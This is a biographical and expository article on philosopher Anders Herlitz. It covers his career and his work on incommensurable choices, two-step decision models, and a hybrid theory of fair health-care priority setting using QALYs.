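# Anders Herlitz: career and work on hard choices, health care and fair prediction

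## Who is Anders Herlitz, and what path led to Stockholm and Lund?

Anders Herlitz is a Swedish philosopher who studies decisions that the usual ways of comparing options don't settle. He is professor of practical philosophy (ethics, value and action) at Lund University and has also been a researcher at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm since 2018. His Lund staff page lists value theory, distributive theory and population-level bioethics as his main fields.

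Those labels cover three questions. The first is how to choose when no option is best. A town with money for either a concert hall or a nature reserve may find that neither is better. They don't seem equally good either, since a few extra trees in the reserve would not settle the choice. The second is how a society should share scarce health care. A region might spend its last million on a drug that gives a few very ill patients another year, or on screening that gives thousands of fairly healthy people a few more weeks. The third is when a decision based on a statistical prediction is fair to groups. A bank that uses forecasts of repayment to decide on loans may turn away reliable borrowers from one group more often than equally reliable borrowers from another.

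The choice between the concert hall and the reserve is a case of value incommensurability. In Herlitz's broad sense, two options are incommensurable when it is not determinately true that either is better or that they are equally good. The health budget example belongs to population-level bioethics, the ethics of health decisions that concern groups rather than individual patients. Researchers there often count benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), a unit that combines length of life with its health-related quality. *Lifetime QALY prioritarianism in priority setting* (Ottersen, Maestad and Norheim, 2014) explains that the usual calculation multiplies years by a factor that runs from 0 for death to 1 for full health. In an example from *Health, priority to the worse off, and time* (Herlitz, 2018), one person has forty years of full health and then forty at 0.3, which makes 40 +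 12 = 52 QALYs. Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. A prioritarian may therefore favour the drug for the very ill even if the screening would produce more QALYs in total.

### Florence and the thesis on value conflicts

Herlitz studied in Sweden and France before taking a doctorate at the European University Institute in Florence, a graduate university that European states run together. The degree was in political and social sciences, according to Rutgers University's *Anders Herlitz*, although Herlitz has since published mostly philosophy. Herlitz defended the thesis on 8 June 2012. Christine Chwaszcza, who had moved from the institute to the University of Cologne, supervised it. The other members of the examining board were Dennis Patterson of the institute, Steven Lukes of New York University and John Skorupski of the University of St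 Andrews.

University of Gothenburg's *Anders Herlitz* lists earlier talks on some of the thesis's themes. In 2010 Herlitz spoke in Rome on torture as a moral dilemma, and in Lisbon on biases in how the alternatives in a dilemma are described. The second theme became central to the thesis.

Herlitz's *Choice: An essay on pluralism, value conflicts and decision-making* (2012) starts from a mild form of value pluralism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) defines moral pluralism as the view that there are many different moral values. Herlitz needs only the prima facie version, which hardly anyone denies: people appear to care about several things, such as honesty, welfare and loyalty, and these sometimes conflict. Herlitz then argues that value conflicts come in many kinds, and that values differ in how far they allow comparison. Only some conflicts look like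 trade-offs with a rough exchange rate.

Herlitz calls the next difficulty the problem with representation. Before people can weigh options they have to describe them, and every description includes some features and leaves out others. Suppose a council is thinking of closing a village clinic. The councillors will think about different considerations depending on whether the papers describe the closure as a saving that will pay for a new ward in town or as an hour's drive for elderly patients.

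This is a problem for monism, the view that all values come down to one, such as happiness. A monist hopes to resolve every conflict by asking which option contains more of that value, but the answer can change with the facts chosen to describe the options. Herlitz concludes that a model of values has to account for both the currencies in which values count and the way people form their representations of the world, a position called explanatory pluralism. A monist could reply that a bad description is a factual mistake, which a complete description would correct. That may be true in principle, but it doesn't much help a council that has to vote soon, and Herlitz's subject is what it is like to make such a choice.

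Herlitz goes on to test the main methods of decision. Maximizing methods pick the option with the most value. Rule-following methods bring the case under a principle and apply it. Approaches in the tradition of Aristotle rely on judgment, the trained ability to see what a particular situation calls for. Herlitz finds some merit in all of them, but argues that none accounts for the complexities of choosing in a value conflict. The earlier steps of the argument suggest where the gaps lie:

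- Maximizing needs a common measure, and some conflicts seem to lack one.
- A principle applies only after somebody has classified the case, and the classification already depends on a representation.
- Judgment copes better with particulars. Still, a wise person also sees the case under some description, and an appeal to wisdom does not show which description to trust.

Herlitz proposes that we stop looking for a single best method. Instead, the methods serve as heuristic tools that each succeed part of the time, and the person deciding matches tools to situations by "interpretative and creative reasoning". In the clinic case, that might mean counting costs to rule out wasteful plans, keeping a principle about emergency cover, and then asking whether a mobile clinic would change the question. Herlitz accepts that the approach is procedural, in that it concerns how to reason and does not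 fix the right answer in advance. Herlitz also holds that values and decisions shape each other, so a councillor may discover, or settle, how much rural care matters to them by having to vote on it.

The matching step looks like the weak point. If one councillor sees the case as a matter of counting costs and another sees it as a matter of rights, the decision depends on whose reading is better, and a procedural approach offers them little except more reasoning. Herlitz's later papers address the same problem with different tools, mainly formal conditions on what counts as an acceptable choice. One example is the 2018 analysis of two-step models, which apply primary criteria first and then a secondary criterion to the remaining options.

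### Gothenburg, Oxford, Rutgers and Harvard

After Florence, Herlitz did postdoctoral work at Gothenburg, Oxford, Rutgers in New Jersey, and Harvard. A Marie Curie fellowship (a European Union grant for researchers who move between countries) supported time at Rutgers and Gothenburg, according to Herlitz's page at the Institute for Futures Studies. The university profiles give no dates for these stays, but the publications indicate a rough order.

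Herlitz began working on medicine early in his career. By October 2013 he and Christian Munthe, a philosopher at Gothenburg, were presenting work on the care of adolescents with diabetes, including at an international congress on childhood diabetes held in the city. The main paper from this work appeared in *Health Communication* in 2016, with Marianne Törner and Gun Forsander as co-authors. It targeted two popular ideals: person-centred care, which starts from the patient's own situation and aims, and shared decision making, in which the patient and the clinician settle the treatment together.

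Diabetes is a hard test for both ideals because the patient carries out most of the treatment at home. A fifteen-year-old may agree to a sensible plan at the clinic and then fail to measure blood sugar or take insulin at a friend's house. In the abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, Herlitz, Munthe and their co-authors argue that standard models of shared decisions assume capacities that patients often lack, so that applying the models can do harm. They propose a complementary approach, which they call counseling, self-care, adherence. In this approach, the clinician reaches a good decision with the patient and also makes sure that the patient is able to act on it, an ability called "executive autonomy" in the paper's title.

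The team illustrates the argument with examples from a study of adolescent diabetes care. Such examples can show that the failure is real, but not how common it is. The proposal also contains a tension, which Herlitz and Munthe had flagged in the title of their 2013 talks by referring to two potentially conflicting ethical dimensions of shared decisions. A clinician who works on a teenager's ability to follow a plan may end up steering the teenager towards plans that are easy to follow. In a 2019 book chapter, the pair discussed the role of families, who can both help and complicate matters when a young patient does not keep to treatment.

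Herlitz was probably at Oxford when he wrote some of his short pieces for *Practical Ethics*, the university's ethics blog, in 2014 and 2015. They discussed pacifism, revenge, the ethics of news and, in one title, whether to replace professional sports with pâté baking. A piece on the penal code appeared in *Philosophers Take On the World*, a 2016 collection edited by David Edmonds.

During these years Herlitz also worked with David Horan on how to measure need. A need can be fully met. A child who has had the measles vaccine, for example, does not need the same dose again. Herlitz and Horan call such goals capped objectives, in contrast to the measures economists commonly use, on which more is always better. In a 2017 paper they built an indicator of how far a population's needs are met under scarcity, inspired by the Foster–Greer–Thorbecke poverty measures. They had applied the idea of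 need to health care planning in a 2016 companion paper, when most earlier measures in that field dealt with maximizing health or with equity.

The firmest date for Herlitz's time at Harvard is January 2018, when the paper with the 52-QALY example appeared. In it, Herlitz gives affiliations with both the philosophy department at Gothenburg and the Department of Global Health and Population at the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. The paper is about who counts as worse off when people's health varies over their lives, which matters to anyone who wants to give the worse off priority.

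Nir Eyal, a political philosopher and bioethicist, worked in the same department. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists an associate professorship there from 2015 to 2019, followed by a chair at Rutgers and the founding directorship of its Center for Population-Level Bioethics. Eyal and Herlitz both worked on economic ordeals, which are small, deliberate obstacles, such as a long form or a wait in line, meant to put off people who need a service less. Herlitz moderated a panel on ordeals at Harvard University on a Saturday 6 May, which suggests 2017, and Eyal was among the speakers. The two later introduced a symposium on ordeals in *Economics and Philosophy* (2021), to which Herlitz also contributed an article on how to weigh the burdens ordeals place on people against the better outcomes they bring.

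Their other joint paper, *Input and output in distributive theory*, is more abstract. Theories of fair distribution use features of potential recipients, such as how badly off or how deserving they are. But these features can depend on what one decides. A patient who will go blind without surgery is badly off if the surgeons do nothing and quite well off if they operate. Eyal and Herlitz examine how theories differ over which of the possible situations determines the patient's claim, so two people who both favor "priority to the worse off" may disagree about who is worse off.

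### Stockholm: health, climate and prediction

Herlitz joined the Institute for Futures Studies in 2018 and was also adjunct associate professor in the philosophy department at Stockholm University. Herlitz's main work at the institute was leading "Good and just allocation of health-related resources", a project the Swedish Research Council funded from 2018 to 2023. Herlitz's personal page at the institute still lists Herlitz as leading the project, but the institute's *Good and just allocation of health-related resources* marks it as completed.

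The project was about how to allocate health resources across a population. Some theorists evaluate allocations directly, using substantive principles such as "maximize health" or "make health more equal". Others evaluate how the decision was made, for instance whether the people who made it deliberated properly. Herlitz wanted to use both approaches. Substantive principles can explain why certain allocations are unacceptable even when the procedure was fair. For example, denying all care to an unpopular minority would be wrong even if a flawless vote approved it. But if values like total health and equality cannot be compared precisely, the principles will often permit several allocations, and the preferences of the affected population can then play a role in choosing among them. The work was purely theoretical, based in philosophy and drawing on health economics and political theory about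 deliberation. Its main result was a hybrid theory of allocation.

Herlitz was also a core member of the institute's research programme "Climate ethics and future generations". He has published much less on climate than on health. His most direct work on climate is a 2019 chapter with Nicole Hassoun on climate change and sustainable development, which discusses how to think about justice between states and between individuals. The distinction matters because a burden-sharing deal that is fair to a poor country as a whole might still favour its rich citizens over its poor ones. Some of his health work also relates to climate. In 2016 Herlitz and Horan presented their capped objectives at a climate ethics and economics workshop at Duke University. In 2023 Herlitz, Munthe and Erik Malmqvist commented on a proposal to bring environmental sustainability into clinical ethics. They supported the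 aim, but argued that a "green" bioethics has to look beyond the health of individual patients, and that environmental considerations can override what a patient asks for.

Hassoun has regularly co-written with Herlitz on global questions, and has been a full professor of philosophy at Binghamton University from 2018, according to Hassoun's *Curriculum Vitae*. Besides the climate chapter, the two wrote a 2019 survey of proposals for how states and international organizations should distribute global health resources, and they belonged to the larger group that wrote on COVID-19 vaccine allocation in 2021. With the social scientist Adel Daoud and S. V. Subramanian, Herlitz wrote a 2022 paper on how to use distributive justice to calibrate the International Monetary Fund's policies.

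Herlitz's closest collaborator on incommensurability is the philosopher Henrik Andersson. They published their first joint paper in 2018, on an argument by John Broome against unconventional comparative relations, and later edited the book *Value Incommensurability*. Herlitz turned to prediction last, publishing the chapter "Predictive fairness" in 2022. He then worked with the philosopher Michele Loi and the computer scientist Hoda Heidari to propose a principle of fair equality of chances for decisions based on predictions.

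### The chair in Lund

It is unclear exactly when Herlitz became a professor at Lund, but late 2024 or early 2025 is a reasonable guess. Herlitz's staff page listed the title by 12 February 2025, and Lund University's *Open lecture by Anders Herlitz* (2025), which announces a lecture on 11 June that year, describes Herlitz as "recently" promoted to professor. Herlitz still holds the research post in Stockholm.

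Lund University lists 54 publications by Anders Herlitz. One of the newest, the 2025 article "Effectiveness analysis and value incommensurability", connects the old problem of options that resist ranking with the methods health planners use to rank them.

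## How can a choice be justified when the options cannot be ranked?

Much of Herlitz's work since the 2012 thesis assumes that some options cannot be ranked, and not just because the person choosing doesn't know enough. The most influential argument for this assumption is the small improvement argument. Joseph Raz, Derek Parfit and Ruth Chang have all used versions of it, and decision theorists have discussed a similar argument about preferences since the 1950s.

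### The small improvement argument

In *Nondeterminacy and reasonable choice* (2022), Herlitz gives the example of Cleo, who has to choose between joining the diplomatic corps and becoming a civil rights lawyer. As a diplomat she could see the world and promote human rights abroad. As a lawyer she could defend minorities in her home town and raise a family near her friends. Neither career seems better to her. If the diplomatic salary turned out to be slightly higher than she thought, diplomacy would be a better option than before, because Cleo likes money. But it would be odd if a small raise settled the choice in favour of diplomacy.

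The raise would have settled it if x and y had been equally good, because anything better than x is also better than whatever is exactly as good as x. Step by step:

1. Neither x nor y is better than the other.
2. x+ is better than x.
3. x+ is not better than y.
4. If x and y were equally good, x+ would be better than y.
5. So x and y are not equally good either.

The logic is hard to fault, so critics dispute the premises. Someone who thinks every comparison has an answer can say that one career is better and Cleo just doesn't know which. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability* (2022), reply that more information doesn't seem to help in such cases. No amount of study or expert advice would have told Jean-Paul Sartre's student whether to join the French resistance or stay with his mother. This is some evidence for their view, but not proof, since an answer may exist even if nobody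 can find it.

A critic can also deny that x+ is better than x. Nien-hê Hsieh has suggested that values are "clumpy", meaning that value comes in coarse grades. A small raise could then leave diplomacy in the same grade. This reply is less convincing for Cleo, who would plainly rather have the same job with more pay.

### Incomparability, parity or vagueness?

Philosophers who accept the argument disagree about what explains its conclusion. Raz thinks x and y are incomparable, so no positive relation of value holds between them.

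Chang thinks they are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good. She argues for this by comparing a novelist with a poet. If the novelist is made worse in tiny steps, the poet eventually becomes obviously better, so that bad novelist is comparable with the poet. Chang holds that a tiny change along one dimension can't turn two comparable things into incomparable ones, so reversing the steps one at a time shows that the original novelist must be comparable with the poet too. Luke Elson has asked whether this is a version of the puzzle about heaps, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into a non-heap, yet removing enough grains does.

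John Broome attributes the difficulty to vagueness. One of the three ordinary relations holds between Cleo's careers, but which one is indeterminate, much as it can be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald. In 1997 Broome also argued that vagueness leaves no room for parity or incomparability. His argument relies on the collapsing principle. Roughly, if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y.

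Suppose we gradually raise the salary Cleo would earn as a diplomat. At some point diplomacy becomes better than law, and presumably that point is blurry. If the careers start out on a par, then in the blurry zone it is false that law is better, but neither true nor false that diplomacy is. The collapsing principle then implies that diplomacy is better, so the zone isn't blurry after all. Parity would therefore need a perfectly sharp boundary, which is hard to believe. On Broome's own view, the problem doesn't arise, because it isn't false in the middle zone that law is better.

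Many philosophers reject Broome's collapsing principle because of counterexamples. Suppose two people own three books each, and one of them also owns a thick pamphlet that is a borderline case of a book. It is false that the other person owns more books, and unclear whether the pamphlet's owner does. The collapsing principle implies that the pamphlet's owner has more books, which seems wrong. In *A more plausible collapsing principle*, Herlitz and Andersson (2018) propose a weaker principle that avoids the most common type of counterexample, and argue that it is at least as intuitive as Broome's.

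That makes Broome's argument harder to dismiss, but it doesn't show that he is right. Herlitz has mostly avoided taking sides. The broad definition of incommensurability, like the older term "nondeterminacy", covers all three explanations, and the problems of choice below arise whichever one is correct.

### Choosing when nothing is best

In standard rational choice theory, a choice is rational only if the chosen option is at least as good as every alternative. Cleo has no such option, so none of her choices would be rational by this standard. Amartya Sen relaxes the standard to allow any option that isn't worse than any alternative. Herlitz extends this to cover vagueness by allowing Cleo to choose any determinately maximal option, one that is not determinately worse than any available alternative. If x, x+ and y are all available, she can't choose x, because x+ is the same job with better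 pay, but she may choose x+ or y.

Suppose there are only two acceptable ways of making "a good car" precise, one that gives more weight to comfort and one that gives more weight to speed. The formal version in Herlitz's chapter also rules out a car that is worse than one rival if comfort matters more and worse than another if speed matters more, even though neither rival is determinately better than it.

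The relaxed standard allows dynamic choice inconsistency when choices come in sequence. Suppose Cleo first chooses between x+ and y, and takes y, the law job. The standard permits this, since y is not determinately worse than x+. A week later the diplomatic corps offers her x, the post at the original, lower salary. She may swap y for x, since x is not determinately worse than y. But now she has x when she could have had x+. She has made two permissible choices and ended up with an option she was not allowed to pick when all three were available.

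If the corps now offers to restore the higher salary for a small fee, Cleo should pay, because x+ is better than x. She would then be paying for something she could have had for free. If the sequence could repeat, she could ruin herself without ever breaking the rule. Herlitz calls this a weak kind of money pump, weak in the sense that the rule permits the first two steps but doesn't require them.

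Edward McClennen argued that rational people make a plan and stick to it. Andersson and Herlitz ask why it should be irrational to revise a plan, given how the options compare. Wlodek Rabinowicz has suggested reasoning backwards from the final choice, but Andersson and Herlitz object that this can rule out maximal options. *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* defends a third approach, in which people settle the indeterminacy arbitrarily and their earlier choices then constrain later ones.

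In *Stable and unstable choices* (2019; in print 2020), Herlitz also proposes that it is irrational to accept a method of choice if choosing a maximal option can make that option non-maximal. Some theories of distribution that give weight to the status quo fail this test, and Herlitz argues that we should therefore reject them. To illustrate, suppose a theory gives the only treatment slot to whoever is currently worse off. Ann is worse off than Bo, so she gets the slot. If that decision counts as the new status quo, Bo is now worse off and should have it instead. Once Bo has it, the slot should go back to Ann.

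Even for a single choice, the fact that an option is maximal can seem insufficient to justify picking it. Cleo can settle a choice between two equally good options by flipping a coin, but Chang thinks that a coin flip between incommensurable options leaves a "resolutional remainder", a further question about how to resolve the matter. Herlitz adds that "this is not worse than anything else" is a weaker justification than "this is at least as good as everything else". Both worries make it tempting to add a second criterion.

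### Two-step models

A two-step model first uses primary criteria to discard every option that isn't determinately maximal, and then uses a secondary criterion to choose among those left. For the second step, Chang's version relies on reasons that people create by an act of will, while Norman Daniels's version for health policy uses public deliberation. In Barbro Fröding and Martin Peterson's version, a virtuous person turns to non-moral reasons when the moral ones don't settle the choice. Herlitz had also recommended two-step models for clinical decisions and health budgets.

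The main result of *Nondeterminacy, two-step models and justified choice* (Herlitz 2019) is that two-step models can violate basic contraction consistency, the requirement that an option permissible in a set stays permissible when other options are removed. For example, if soup is a permissible choice from the full menu, it should still be permissible after the kitchen runs out of fish. The result is partly a problem for Herlitz's own proposals.

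The chapter in the 2022 volume illustrates the violation with three wines:

- X is a Chablis, Y a Pinot Grigio and Z a Bordeaux.
- The primary criterion is how enjoyable the wine is. X is better than Y, and Z is incommensurable with both.
- The secondary criterion is how environmentally friendly the production is. Y comes first, then Z, then X.

With all three wines available, the first step eliminates the Pinot Grigio because the Chablis is more enjoyable. Of the remaining two, the Bordeaux is greener, so the model selects it. If the shop has only the Pinot Grigio and the Bordeaux, both survive the first step because neither is determinately less enjoyable. The model then selects the Pinot Grigio because it is greener. Removing the Chablis therefore makes the Bordeaux impermissible, even though the buyer wasn't going to take the Chablis.

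Skipping the first step and comparing the wines in pairs doesn't help. X beats Y on enjoyment, Y beats Z on the environment, and Z beats X on the environment, so the ranking is circular. Herlitz (2020), in *Nondeterminacy, cycles and rational choice*, concludes that every option can have another that beats it, in which case the standard criteria permit none of them. Theorists have special methods for choosing from a circular ranking, but here the usual ones would permit all three wines, including the Pinot Grigio, which is determinately less enjoyable than the Chablis.

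### The supervaluationist remedy

Herlitz's remedy is to restrict what can serve as a secondary criterion, using an idea from supervaluationism, a theory of vague words. "Tall" has no exact cut-off, but we could make it precise by drawing a line at 180 centimetres, or at 185. Supervaluationists call a way of making a word precise an "admissible precisification" if it respects whatever is already clear. For example, no admissible precisification makes the shorter of two people tall and the taller one not. A sentence is "supertrue" if it is true on every admissible precisification, as "a person of two metres is tall" presumably is.

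Herlitz proposes that a secondary criterion should work like an admissible precisification of the primary criteria. It may rank options that the primary criteria leave unranked, but it may not reverse any ranking they give. Environmental friendliness fails in the wine case because it puts Y above X. A criterion such as "light, refreshing wines are better than rich ones" passes, and so does the opposite criterion, because both concern what makes a wine enjoyable and both leave the Chablis above the Pinot Grigio.

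Here is what happens with the original tiebreaker and with the three possible tiebreakers that keep X above Y:

| Order on the tiebreaker | Choice from X, Y and Z | Choice from Y and Z | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y, Z, X | Z | Y | No |
| X, Y, Z | X | Y | Yes |
| X, Z, Y | X | Z | Yes |
| Z, X, Y | Z | Z | Yes |

The choice can move from X to Y or Z when X is no longer available. The problem arises only when the model drops a winning option that is still available. More generally, the remedy works because, if the tiebreaker never reverses a ranking from the first step, its top option can't be one that the first step eliminated. The model therefore always picks the top option in a single ranking, and removing a lower option doesn't change which one is at the top.

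The same restriction helps Cleo, provided she keeps to one tiebreaker. If that tiebreaker ranks law above the better-paid diplomatic post, it also ranks law above the worse-paid one, so she won't give up law for the worse-paid post and end up worse off.

The condition is stricter than the wine case needs. Two more orders put Y above X (Y, X, Z and Z, Y, X), and neither causes an inconsistency here. But an unrelated criterion that is harmless for one set of wines can lead to an inconsistency in another, so anyone who wants a guarantee of consistency in advance needs something like Herlitz's condition.

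People who can't decide between two bottles on taste often take the one that is better for the environment. This seems sensible, but the guarantee in Herlitz's proposal holds only if they don't adopt it as a general policy. They could instead count the environment among the primary criteria from the start. Then the Chablis may no longer be determinately better than the Pinot Grigio, in which case fewer wines would drop out in the first step and the buyer would need another tiebreaker. In his work on health care, Herlitz looks to collective commitments for tiebreakers of the right kind.

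### Is it irrational to be inconsistent?

All of this matters only if basic contraction consistency is a real requirement, and breaking it looks reasonable in some familiar cases. In an example of Sen's, a polite guest declines the last apple in the bowl but would take one if there were two. Removing an apple changes the guest's choice from taking an apple to taking nothing, yet the guest does not seem irrational.

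The usual reply is that taking the last apple is a different option from taking one of two, because only the first is rude. Broome points out that we can always redescribe options in this way, so we need a good reason to do it. There is a good reason in the guest's case, but it is harder to find one for the wine, since the Pinot Grigio tastes the same and is made the same way whether or not there is a Chablis next to it. The wine case therefore looks like a better example of irrationality than the apple case.

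A defender of two-step models could still accept the inconsistency and say that there is a decisive reason against the Pinot Grigio only while the Chablis is available. Herlitz grants that this position is possible but thinks most people would prefer a view without such violations. That is a guess about what people would accept, and it gives little argument against someone who is happy with the inconsistency. The requirement seems most compelling when a decision must be justified to the people it affects. Patients could reasonably object if they lost a treatment only because the planners had also considered a third policy without adopting it.

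Herlitz has been less strict about rationality elsewhere. *Non-transitive better than relations and rational choice* (Herlitz 2020) discusses views on which A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. Such views lead to money pumps, but Herlitz argues that if the reasons for a view of what is good are compelling enough, we should keep the view and revise our method of decision. A defender of green tiebreakers could argue the same way. One possible answer is that a two-step model is itself a method of decision, so by Herlitz's reasoning it is what we should revise. The defender may reply that caring about the environment is a value and not a method.

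No published reply seems to challenge the 2019 result directly. The closest thing to a challenge concerns a different part of Herlitz's view, the claim that options can remain incommensurable after changes that would make equally good options unequal.

### Persistence

A relation between two options is persistent to the extent that it continues to hold when the options get better or worse. Equal goodness has no persistence, because any improvement to one option, however small, breaks the tie. Suppose x and y are equally good, and x+ is better than x. If x+ were also exactly as good as y, then x and x+ would be equally good, which contradicts the assumption that x+ is better.

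Two options can remain incommensurable after one improves slightly, as they do when Cleo hears about the small raise. A larger improvement can end the incommensurability, and a tenfold salary might well settle the matter for her. Because incommensurability can persist through small improvements, secondary criteria are useful for more than breaking exact ties. If we needed them only for exact ties, we would hardly ever need them, and even correcting a rounding error would break the tie and make them irrelevant.

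Persistence also matters for spectrum arguments. Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018), in *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*, describe a sequence of experiences, each a little less painful but longer than the one before. Each seems worse than the one before it, yet the last, a very long and very mild pain, seems better than the first. If all these judgements are true, "better than" is circular. One way out is to say that two neighbours somewhere in the sequence are on a par. Herlitz (2020), in *Spectrum arguments, parity and persistency*, argues that this works only if parity is persistent to the right degree, which roughly means that it can survive some changes but not all. If it survived every change, the mild pain at the end could never be better than the agony at the start.

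Andersson and Garcia (2025), in *Persistent Value Relations*, argue that both equality and parity have "stubborn" kinds. This may be consistent with what Herlitz says about equal goodness, although it seems to contradict it. The proof above is about improvements, and adding more of something doesn't always make an option better, so both claims can be true if equality survives only changes that aren't improvements. Someone who thinks equality survives a real improvement would have to give up the idea that two things exactly as good as a third are as good as each other.

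### The 2022 volume

The twelve chapters of the open-access volume *Value Incommensurability* cover what incommensurability is, its role in ethical theory, its consequences for decisions, and what happens when we add risk. Broome and Chang continue their dispute in the opening chapters. Broome no longer relies on the collapsing principle and argues instead that only vagueness can explain our intuitions about hard cases. Chang argues that hard cases are cases of parity, not vagueness. In a later chapter, Gustaf Arrhenius finds that accepting incommensurability avoids some paradoxes about the value of different populations but not others.

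The chapters on risk discuss a puzzle from Caspar Hare that Cleo's case doesn't raise. Suppose an apple and a pear are incommensurable for you, and adding ten cents to one of them doesn't change that. One lottery gives you an apple if a coin lands heads and a pear if it lands tails. Another swaps the fruits and adds ten cents to either prize. However the coin lands, the two lotteries' prizes are incommensurable. But the second lottery offers the same chance of each fruit and a guaranteed extra ten cents, so it seems clearly better. Rabinowicz argues that one action can be better than another in this way if the outcomes are on a par, but leaves open whether the same holds if they are incomparable. Ryan Doody argues that for people with incomplete preferences, no plausible decision theory can satisfy both a dominance principle and transitivity.

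Herlitz's chapter goes beyond the 2019 article by asking where the restriction on tiebreakers comes from. It outlines three possible sources without choosing between them. The restriction could come from incommensurability itself, if the relation has properties that determine how we should respond to it. It could come from the reasons, if a consideration can't be a valid secondary reason when acting on it would lead to inconsistency. Or it could come from rationality, as a demand on the strategies people use. If the restriction comes from the reasons, the environment was never a valid basis for picking the greener wine, but if it comes from rationality, that reason may be valid and the mistake is in the buyer's strategy.

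## How should scarce health resources be shared?

Behind Herlitz's project in Stockholm lay a dispute over whether to rely on substantive principles or fair procedures. Defenders of procedures expect reasonable people to keep disagreeing about values, such as whether to maximize health, meet the greatest needs or reduce inequality, so they describe a fair way to decide rather than a principle to follow.

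The most influential procedure is Norman Daniels's "accountability for reasonableness". It has four conditions:

- Decision makers rely only on relevant reasons.
- They decide openly, so that the public can see those reasons.
- People can appeal against the decisions.
- Somebody enforces the decisions.

Herlitz (2024), in *Incommensurability and healthcare priority setting*, accepts something from both approaches but thinks that neither works alone.

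### Principles without a procedure

Maximizing health can't be the only principle. *Toward a Hybrid Theory of How to Allocate Health-related Resources* (Herlitz 2023) compares two policies. One cures ten people of cancer and gives each of them 30 years in perfect health, a total of 300 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). The other gives eye-training devices to 11,000 people at risk of nearsightedness, which raises each person's health by 0.01 for three years, a total of 330 QALYs. Someone who maximizes QALYs has to choose the eye training.

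Most people would therefore want to consider need as well, which is greater the more serious the condition and the more a person can benefit. The 2023 paper measures severity-weighted ill health with the Foster–Greer–Thorbecke poverty formula, which also inspired Herlitz's earlier work with David Horan on measuring need:

(1/N) × Σ ((z − yᵢ)/z)^α

z is the number of QALYs in a lifetime of perfect health, yᵢ is the number person i can expect, and N is the size of the population. The sum covers everyone below z. A higher α gives more weight to large shortfalls. The result of the formula as printed rises as health gets worse, but Herlitz treats scores close to 1 as good, so the result has to be subtracted from 1.

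Suppose perfect health is 80 QALYs, and one patient can expect 60 and another 40. A clinic can give the first patient 10 more QALYs or the second patient 8 more.

| Choice | QALYs gained | Need score, α = 1 | Need score, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help the patient at 60 | 10 | 0.688 | 0.867 |
| Help the patient at 40 | 8 | 0.675 | 0.889 |

With α at 1, the score counts QALYs up to the benchmark, so it agrees with health maximization. With α at 2, it favours the sicker patient. The idea of need doesn't determine which α is right, or how many QALYs a society should give up for a better need score.

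A philosopher could fix all these numbers and get a complete principle, which ranks every pair of options. Herlitz objects that such a principle imposes one exact weighting of values on every society that accepts it, and leaves citizens no influence over how their own hospitals spend money. This objection is weak if one weighting is correct, because people can't reasonably object to being held to a correct answer. But Herlitz believes the values don't determine an exact weighting, which would make the objection much stronger.

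### A procedure without principles

A committee could meet Daniels's four conditions and still decide to always put men before women, or to hire an expensive contractor who does no better work than a cheap one. The members might well object to such proposals, but the conditions don't guarantee that they will.

Daniels could reply that a patient's sex is not a relevant reason. Herlitz grants that the relevance condition may be partly substantive. But then the reply works only because it relies on a principle, so the procedure is already a kind of hybrid.

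Herlitz (2016) argued in *The limited impact of indeterminacy for healthcare rationing* that people are too quick to replace principles with a procedure when the principles are indeterminate. The principles still settle some cases and leave only others open, so a theory needs both principles and a procedure.

### The hybrid theory

The 2023 theory has two steps. Decision-makers first use principles to rule out ineligible options, then choose one of the rest based on reasons grounded in collective commitments.

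Herlitz compares two allocations. Allocation A produces 30,000 QALYs and has a need score of 0.5, while B produces 20,000 QALYs and scores 0.7. Neither seems better, and one extra QALY would not make A better, so they don't seem equally good either. If a third allocation, C, produces 18,000 QALYs and scores 0.6, B beats it on both QALYs and need, so planners should discard C. A and B are both maximal and move on to the second step. An earlier version, in *Committing to Priorities* (Herlitz 2018), used a more cautious filter, which removed an option only if it was worse than some alternative and not better in any relevant dimension.

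The second step adapts Ruth Chang's idea that people can create reasons by an act of will. They can do this only when given reasons, the ones we find in the world or in our desires, don't settle the choice. Cleo, for example, could give herself a reason to become a lawyer by committing to that life.

Citizens would have to make this commitment themselves, knowingly and purposefully, through liberal-democratic institutions and after a public debate. Voting in an ordinary general election isn't enough. No individual can make the commitment for a whole society, since that would be dictatorial. Herlitz also rejects relying on Rousseau's general will, which the people may have without knowing it, because policy makers could too easily pass off their own opinions as the will of the people.

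A society might commit itself to solidarity with the weak, to merit or to transparent technocracy. Solidarity would presumably favour B. A society could also commit itself to QALY maximization, though Herlitz finds this unattractive, and it would then choose A. Even then, some allocations with high QALY totals would be ruled out. One with 30,100 QALYs and a need score of 0.1 would probably be worse than A overall, and if so, the first step would already have removed it.

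Herlitz argues that hard cases aren't rare, in reply to the possible objection that a general theory shouldn't be built around unusual dilemmas. He says planners can divide a budget in countless ways, and once they have rejected the obviously bad plans, the rest tend to be good in very different ways. This is plausible, although he gives no count of actual decisions.

The bigger problem is that a commitment can leave hard choices unsettled. "Solidarity with the weak" helps with A and B, but it gives little guidance on whether to fund care for severe depression or for a rare childhood disease. Herlitz also thinks that contemporary societies haven't made commitments of the right kind. For now, the theory gives them a reason to hold a debate, but a health ministry can't use it to choose between the two allocations.

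### Why not call the remaining options equally good?

Herlitz argues against the simpler approach of treating every option that survives the first step as equally good and letting the public choose. He thinks such ties would break too easily, since a small improvement to one option would make it better than the others.

In one example, a planner has $1 billion and two excellent plans. P produces more QALYs, and Q meets more of the most pressing needs. The planner then finds a small error in the budget for P, which leaves enough money to give an eye-training device to Dennis, who has some risk of becoming nearsighted. If P and Q were equally good, the device would make P better, and the public would no longer have a say in how the billion dollars is spent. If the plans are incommensurable, a small improvement to P need not make it better than Q, so incommensurability leaves much more room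 for public decisions.

### Are created reasons better tiebreakers?

Planners could also add another principle as a tiebreaker, such as helping the group that has waited longest, but an unrestricted tiebreaker can violate basic contraction consistency, as the environmental criterion did with the wines. Herlitz thinks that reasons created by a decision process can avoid this problem, because people can put conditions on the reasons they create but not on given reasons. For example, if the principles establish only that benefits to the worse off matter more, a citizens' assembly could decide how much more.

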